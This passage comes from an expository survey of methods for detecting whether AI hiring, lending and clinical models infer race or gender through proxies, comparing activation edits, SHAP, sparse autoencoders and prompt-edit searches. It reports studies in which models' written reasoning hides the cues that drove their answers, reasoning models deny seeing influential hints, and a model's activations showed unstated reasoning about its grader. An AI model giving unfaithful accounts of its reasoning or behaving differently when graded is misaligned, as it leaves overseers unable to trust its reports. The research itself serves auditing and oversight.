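These problems matter most for negative results. If an edit doesn't change decisions but race can still be decoded from the activations, the model may still be using race. If decisions do change and the controls are good, the edit changed at least part of what the model uses, even if other copies of the information remain.

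### When an edit removes too much

A direction for race may also carry legitimate information. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have a required qualification. The average difference in activations between the groups then partly reflects the qualification, so editing activations along that difference could change hiring decisions even if the model ignored race.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that complete linear erasure can't avoid this problem. Let m₁ be the average activation for qualified applicants and m₀ the average for unqualified ones, and suppose neither depends on race. The average is then 0.6m₁ + 0.4m₀ for white applicants and 0.4m₁ + 0.6m₀ for Black applicants. These are equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case a linear probe can't read the qualification. An edit that makes the two groups' averages equal must therefore either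 destroy the linear signal for the qualification or make average activations differ by race among equally qualified people.

He and colleagues instead remove only the differences between groups within each category of the legitimate variable. They tested this on embeddings of chest X-rays, where a chest tube often accompanies the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost, and it revealed little more about chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

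Researchers can learn the direction in a language model from pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Qualifications are then identical across the two groups, so they can't contribute to the average difference. Matching doesn't remove other things the cue implies, such as class when the cue is a name. *It's How You Ask* (2026) built a direction from differences between women's and men's typical phrasing. Adding it to a model's activations made the answers more hesitant, so the direction represented a style of speech as well as gender.

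Researchers can test whether an edit is selective by measuring its effect on unrelated attributes. In Mistral, Yan and colleagues' edit for gender reduced gender-stereotyped recommendations by 16.9 points and changed racially stereotyped ones by only 0.4. In Qwen3-8B, an edit for race reduced race-related recommendations by 13.0 points but also reduced age-related ones by 10.4. Of the 18 combinations tested, seven significantly reduced the targeted content, and only three of those were selective.

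Edits can also push a model into states that no ordinary text would produce. Yan and colleagues' strongest edit multiplies the component along the direction by −4, which goes far beyond removing it. Hu's strongest edit made Qwen answer "Unknown" in 63% of cases. A changed decision in such a state is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Moving activations to the midpoint between groups or swapping in values from a real applicant is safer. An edit can also eliminate a racial gap by making the model reject everyone, so researchers should report acceptance rates and general ability after the edit.

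### Larger and closed models

Most of these edits involved models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but size isn't a basic obstacle if the weights are available. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) set up tests of activation edits on six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, using a dialect direction learned from 7,000 sentence pairs. However, its tasks concern how models handle the dialect rather than decisions about the speaker.

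*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined the activations of models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt described two candidates and asked the model to choose "1" or "2". The researchers changed one candidate's stated race, gender or disability and measured how far the activations moved towards choosing that person. In Olmo-3-32B, post-training shifted the final-layer activations in favour of Black and female candidates and against disabled ones, which matched the pattern in the model's decisions. The study doesn't test whether models use attributes they infer, because the prompts stated the attributes and the researchers didn't edit the activations.

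Wang and colleagues tested whether post-training causes the preference for Black candidates. They compared ten models before and after post-training and found that the preference was about five times as large afterwards. Part of the increase may reflect greater sensitivity to the whole résumé, because the weights on qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%.

Outside researchers can't run any of these edits on closed models. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could test their edit only on open models. An edit that works on an open model doesn't show that a closed model makes its decisions the same way, especially since Nguyen and Tan's subspace failed within a single model when the prompt format changed. The companies that train closed models could run the tests themselves or give auditors controlled access. Without that access, an auditor can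 still vary the college across many résumés and compare how well the colleges' racial composition and prestige predict the decisions. That would measure the effect of the proxy, but wouldn't show whether the model inferred race.

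## Can explanations or open-ended searches reveal a proxy nobody named?

Probes and activation edits both need examples labelled by race, or at least names that signal it, so someone must first think to test for race. An employer may never suspect that its hiring model infers applicants' first languages, and so never test for it. An auditor who has no particular attribute in mind can only look at what influences the model's decisions and ask whether any of it might be a proxy for something else.

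### Giving credit to the inputs

Feature attribution methods such as SHAP, which the Taiwanese credit study used, divide a prediction among the model's inputs. They need no labels for the excluded attribute, but they score only the inputs the model received, so the excluded attribute never appears in the results.

Suppose a company with two warehouses, North and South, uses a model to score workers for promotion. At North the women work mornings and the men work evenings, and at South it is the other way round. All four groups are the same size. A worker's warehouse alone gives no information about sex, and neither does the shift, but together they identify it exactly. The model starts everyone at 100 points and takes 10 off for either of the two combinations that women have.

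The average score is 95. For a woman who works mornings at North, knowing only her warehouse leaves her expected score at 95, because half the workers there are men. The same is true of her shift. Knowing both lowers it to 90. SHAP gives −5 to whichever input it reveals second and 0 to the other, so each averages −2.5 over the two orders. The auditor sees two harmless-looking inputs with equal influence, although the model penalises every woman and no man.

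Some versions of SHAP also give credit to pairs of inputs, and these would assign the whole −5 to the pair. The auditor would still have to realise that the pair identifies women, which requires staff records or a good guess. There may be too many combinations to check. A model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples, and one proxy in Yeom's crime model combined 58 variables.

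Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points for living in the eastern half of a city and ignores which bank branch applicants use. Half the applicants live in the east, so an eastern applicant scores 5 points above average. Everyone in the east uses the east branch, and nobody else does. The version of SHAP described earlier gives 2.5 of these points to the address and 2.5 to the branch, because the branch alone is enough to predict the score. Another version fills in unknown inputs at random, as if address and branch were unrelated, and gives all 5 points to the address.

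The first version credits an input that the model ignores. It can also make a strong proxy look weak. If ten inputs all carried the same information as the address, each would get half a point, and an auditor who read only the top of the list might miss them all. The second version relies on scores for people who don't exist, such as eastern residents who use the west branch.

Saliency maps leave the auditor with the same job of working out what a highlighted region stands for.

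### Does written reasoning mention the factor?

A language model's written reasoning could in principle mention an attribute that nobody asked about, because it isn't limited to a list of inputs. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that this reasoning often leaves out what changed the answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with an added cue favouring one option. In one version the user suggested an answer, and in another the correct answer to every example question was "(A)". Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points when the cue favoured a wrong answer, but only one of 426 explanations for such answers mentioned the cue.

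Turpin and colleagues also wrote ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups, with a weak clue about each, and then swapped the clues. In one story, GPT-3.5 answered that a Black man was trying to buy drugs, citing his question about prices. When he fidgeted with his pockets instead, it gave the same answer and cited the fidgeting. When the reasoning was inconsistent like this, up to 62.5% of models' answers fitted a stereotype, compared with the 50% expected if stereotypes had no influence.

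Later models have the same weakness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes tests in which models trained to reason denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail of a job, loan or university application and, where the model's decision changed too, checked whether its reasoning cited that detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion had changed the decision. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

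Models differ greatly in how much they mention. One race-related factor appeared in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. One Grok response, for instance, described an applicant called Shanice as probably belonging to an underrepresented minority. This is direct evidence that Grok inferred race from a name, but weaker evidence that it used race in its decisions, since its loan assessments dismissed demographic details as irrelevant.

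*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. That seems right when an explanation is only incomplete, but an auditor looking for an unknown proxy needs what it leaves out. Reasoning can also name a proxy without naming the attribute. A model that rejects someone for living too far from the office may be reporting its reason accurately, but a reader would still have to notice that distance correlates with race.

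Some of what influences a model may never appear in its text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model's activations suggested it was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

### Breaking activations into features

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to search a model for unnamed concepts. An autoencoder converts a layer's activations, h, into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds h as Wz + b. Each number in z is a feature, and the matching column of W is the direction the feature adds to the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and uses no labels for sex or race. A person or a language model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active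 and names it.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a proxy without using gender labels. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

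The team found 67 features that affected the classifier's answers and read examples of each. They judged 55 irrelevant to the job, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Answers that match the profession | Answers that match the gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
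|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features changed the classifier's answers, which is evidence that it used gender. The human judgments were also good. When Marks and colleagues instead used gender labels to choose 55 features, the classifier's answers matched profession equally often and matched gender 54.3% of the time. Individual neurons did not work as a replacement for features because the team could interpret almost none of them.

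But this was an easy case, because the classifier relied on gender for most of its answers, and the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew what it contained. A reviewer might not recognise a feature for an applicant's insurer, or might see a feature for chess clubs and think it relevant to an analyst's job. Autoencoders can also lack a feature for a rare concept. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and increased profession accuracy by 1.7%, but it used gender labels to select the features.

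### Race features in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or white. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best single feature predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

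That feature was active on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. A probe would have given only an accuracy score, whereas the feature shows which words the model associates with Black patients. But Ahsan and Wallace needed patients' recorded race to find the feature. Someone without those records would have had to pick it out from about 16,000 features by its label, and the labels can mislead. A public database labeled one feature as vehicle repairs, but in clinical notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

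To test whether the feature affected decisions, the researchers increased its value and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' reasoning never used a race-related term to explain the answer.

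The effect was large, but race may not account for all of it. Because the feature also responds to violence and prison, increasing it could make the model predict aggression regardless of race. The experiment also increased the feature artificially, so it doesn't show how much the feature affects decisions about ordinary notes.

Removing the feature had mixed results. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46%. But in more realistic tasks, such as finding signs of a disease in a patient's notes or deciding whether to give pain medication, removing all the identified race features barely changed the answers. This left the racial gap unchanged in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. Telling the model not to make assumptions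 based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, although for cocaine abuse it overcorrected.

The prompts in these realistic tests stated the patient's race, and the gaps were statistically significant before any edit. The models were therefore responding to race through something other than the features the researchers removed. An auditor who relied on those features alone would have wrongly concluded that race had almost no effect.

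### Describing activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that produces whole sentences instead of labelled features. The method trains two language models together. One turns an activation vector into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The finished systems captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

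The descriptions can include traits that a user never stated, such as gender or occupation. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, which led the team to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with replies in the original language. This example is close to what an auditor would want, because nobody had set out to test whether the model inferred first languages.

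But the descriptions can be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme of a text right but include made-up details, such as a king who isn't mentioned in a passage about his dynasty. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a system started on implausible claims captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for an ordinary one.

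A description might also just paraphrase the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. All three read the same text, but the descriptions of their activations differed, so at least some of the content must have come from the activations.

To check descriptions against known answers, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book, using either the text or descriptions of Qwen's activations while reading the text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. A model can therefore encode an attribute that it fails to report when asked.

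The team also tested whether the descriptions reveal what influenced an answer. Qwen answered questions in which a symbol marked a wrong option, and a second model read the descriptions to judge whether the symbol had caused the mistake. Improvements to the autoencoder that helped with other tests didn't help with this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Briefly rewarding accurate claims reduced the number of false ones, but rewarding accuracy throughout training made the descriptions vague.

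### Do several detectors agree?

Using many tools together does not necessarily cancel out their errors. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined more than 20 tests for shortcuts in image embeddings and tried 12 of them on artificial data in which the embeddings had no relationship to the group. Three tests reported a shortcut every time. Four others never found one, even when the researchers had planted a very strong shortcut, because they needed information that the artificial data lacked.

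Requiring at least seven of the 12 tests to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it also missed the weakest planted shortcuts, which only five tests flagged. On real chest X-rays, only two to five of the ten tests left after dropping the three unreliable ones detected sex, race or age. All of these tests measure encoding or group gaps and need a group label for every image, so they can't find an attribute that nobody has recorded.

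### Changing the input instead

For text, an easier way to find out whether something matters is to change it and run the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test the tools that read activations. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

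Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (which answer questions about activations). This held for two target models and three predictors. The tools usually described both the detail and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Natural language autoencoders stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

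Each investigation cost about $1 to $2. The comparison favours editing prompts, because the researchers included only behaviours that a prompt edit could explain, and counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points. Bias in hiring is usually much smaller. The tools could only read activations, so the result doesn't apply to experiments that edit activations.

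### Searching for unstated biases

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for smaller effects. Their method needs only the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
2. For each factor, it writes instructions for making two versions of an application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes it. Another model rejects factors whose versions differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
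3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning. If the factor has no effect, the decisions that differ should favour each version about equally often. The test for a significant imbalance is stricter when there are more factors.
4. The search drops any factor that the model's reasoning cites in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

Across seven models, the search found effects of race and gender, always in favour of women and minority groups. It also found factors that earlier studies of these tasks hadn't tested. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking job candidates by 4.0 percentage points, although the job didn't require Spanish. Three models favoured loan applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured applications written in a formal style. Any of these three factors could be a proxy for ethnicity or first language.

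To check the method against known answers, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise particular factors, and either to hide this or to state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because it counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the factor. The test didn't include an unbiased model, so it doesn't measure how often the search would raise a false alarm on one. The statistical correction limits false alarms due to chance, but not those caused by edits that change more than intended.

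The search can also miss a proxy because no model proposes it or because the effect is too small. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on one model, they found a gender effect in all five runs but an effect of English in only four. The fourth step is also a drawback for an auditor interested in proxies, because it removes factors that the model cites openly. One of these was how close a candidate lived to the job, which may well be related to race.

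Proxies formed by combinations of inputs remain difficult to find. In the warehouse example, moving everyone from South to North would lower morning workers' scores by 10 points and raise evening workers' scores by 10. These changes cancel out, so a search only for an imbalance would find nothing. Counting how often the decision changes would reveal that the warehouse matters, and comparing the two shifts would show that its effect reverses between them.

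| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Inputs and scores | The model uses an input |
| Written reasoning | The model's text | The model inferred the attribute, if the text mentions it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations and an autoencoder for that model | Encoding, or use if removing a feature changes the decision |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and two further trained models | Encoding, if the description is true |
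| Search by editing inputs | Prompts and answers | The model uses an input |

An input search is the most practical starting point for a language model, especially a closed one, but it identifies the proxy and not necessarily the attribute behind it. Arcuschin and colleagues followed up the Spanish result with a comparison that suggested the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to knowledge of another language. On an open model, a researcher could also edit a direction for ethnicity and check whether the preference for Spanish speakers disappears.

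X-rays are harder to search this way. An auditor can crop an image or change its contrast, but can't change the patient's race and leave everything else alone. RadDiff can propose unexpected differences between two sets of X-rays, but someone must first decide which sets to compare. To find an attribute nobody suspects, a hospital could look for what the patients the model misclassifies have in common. That might reveal a proxy, or only a group of patients whose disease is harder to see.
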